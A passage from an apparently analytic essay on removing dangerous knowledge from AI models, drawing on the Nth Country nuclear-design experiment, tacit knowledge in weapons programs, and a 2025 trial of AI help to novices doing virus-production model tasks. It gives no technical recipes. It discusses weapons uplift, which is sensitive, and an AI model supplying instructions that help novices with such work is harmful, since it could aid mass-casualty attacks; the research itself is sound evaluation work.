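This is strong evidence against the idea that the secret fits on a few pieces of paper. Unless something important leaked to them, three physicists new to weapon design produced a credible design from public sources, so the danger lay in choosing and combining those sources. The US government has treated the combination as dangerous ever since. By law, any weapon design the physicists produced was secret from the moment they created it, and government reviewers still withhold even the list of public works the physicists used.

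Withholding the list makes sense only if compiling it again would take considerable effort. The decision to withhold it also shows why it is hard to publish an exact boundary around dangerous knowledge, since a precise description of what to remove would help people who would misuse that knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues point out a similar problem with refusals, because a user can learn from them which requests were worth making.

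The physicists thought they had two advantages over the scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They had the large technical literature published since 1945, and they knew that a bomb could be built. The second is a single, valuable fact, but it would be hard to remove from a model without also removing much of the history of the twentieth century.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone with access to a library could have done the same. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they had access to Livermore's computers. They also produced only a design. The laboratory estimated that the plants to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred.

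### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that making nuclear weapons depends so much on skill that the world could lose the ability to do it. If the existing designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

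MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes the Soviet bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, they explain that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists set out to copy it. They were among the best in Europe, and their work had Stalin's highest priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. They spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skill doesn't explain all of the delay. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though some British scientists had worked on the original bomb.

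Livermore itself is another example. In a CIA journal article, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how the laboratory's first two tests failed in the 1950s, although its designers had all the written knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. But the designers were trying new materials and methods, so inexperience may not be the only reason the tests failed.

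At the same laboratory, professionals who had every classified document failed to make a weapon work, and about a decade later three newcomers without those documents designed one that experts thought would work. The two results are compatible because nobody built or tested the newcomers' design, and building it would have required many of the skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. Frank, who ran the briefings on the experiment, also thought that stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts and that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

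But the experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that designing any weapon takes a long apprenticeship. According to Dennis, the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. The newcomers took three years to design a weapon that was too big for a missile but would have fitted in a truck. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The need for tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to building a modern arsenal than to building a single crude weapon, which may be all that a terrorist group wants.

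Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A program that lacks it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, and other governments can use the extra time to respond. The delay shrinks as skills are built into equipment. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Such equipment can let a novice with the right instructions do a task that once required skill, and a model may be able to supply those instructions.

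### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how far written help can take an unskilled person. In the study, run in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff gave no technical instruction and assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

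The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected:

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

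The figures represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better in other ways. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis combining the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success, barely changed it or raised it considerably.

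These results give mixed support to the view that skill is what matters. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and a chatbot can only describe it. But cell culture, which the researchers expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, was much easier than they assumed. Assembling DNA was much harder, and it depends heavily on choosing the right materials, which a text can explain.

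*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models often gave participants incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial's result therefore partly reflects the models of mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and can't show how novices would do with current ones.

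The trial also had too few successes to settle the question even for the models it used. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The tasks were easier than a real project in that participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises. But the trial may have underestimated what AI can do, since participants had only four hours of training in how to use it.

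The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Professionals also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

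### Success as a matter of cost

It may be enough for a removal to make dangerous knowledge slow, expensive or difficult to recover, rather than impossible. A lack of tacit knowledge hinders weapons programs in the same way. By this standard, the knowledge doesn't need a sharp boundary. A developer could remove a roughly defined area of a subject, leave some supporting facts in place, and still succeed if working out the removed knowledge took more time or skill than most dangerous users have.

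The Nth Country physicists needed three years to find the right public sources and put them together. A model that could do this in an afternoon would save a user most of that work. If the model couldn't, the user would still have to do it, even though every source was public. That gives less protection against a government, which can afford to pay three excellent physicists for three years, than against a lone novice, who can't.

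It also depends on whether the model can re-derive the removed knowledge itself. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes an average of $1/p$ attempts. Zhao and colleagues' largest model re-derived Euclid's algorithm in 37.5% of attempts, or about once in every 2.7, and a computer could check each answer immediately. In a laboratory, checking one wrong answer might take weeks, and a novice might not know whether the answer or their own technique was at fault. The same success rate can therefore mean a much longer delay in biology than in programming.

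Benchmarks such as WMDP can't measure how much harder removal makes a task for a person, because they test a model's answers and not what people can do with them. Better evidence would come from a trial like Hong and colleagues', using harmless tasks, in which one group had the original model, another had the model after removal, and a third had only the internet. The removal would have worked if the group with the altered model did about as badly as the internet-only group, and the group with the original model did clearly better.

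Such a test is informative only if the original model helps participants. In the 2025 trial, the model made no detectable difference to whether participants completed the core tasks, so removing its knowledge could hardly have made one either. The trial would also need to record time, expense and failed attempts, because a removal could delay people without changing how many finish. It should include experienced biologists as well as novices, since they are better at spotting a wrong answer and may need only a small hint. It should also check whether the altered model still helps students and doctors with ordinary biology. A good result would apply only to models about as capable as the one in the trial.
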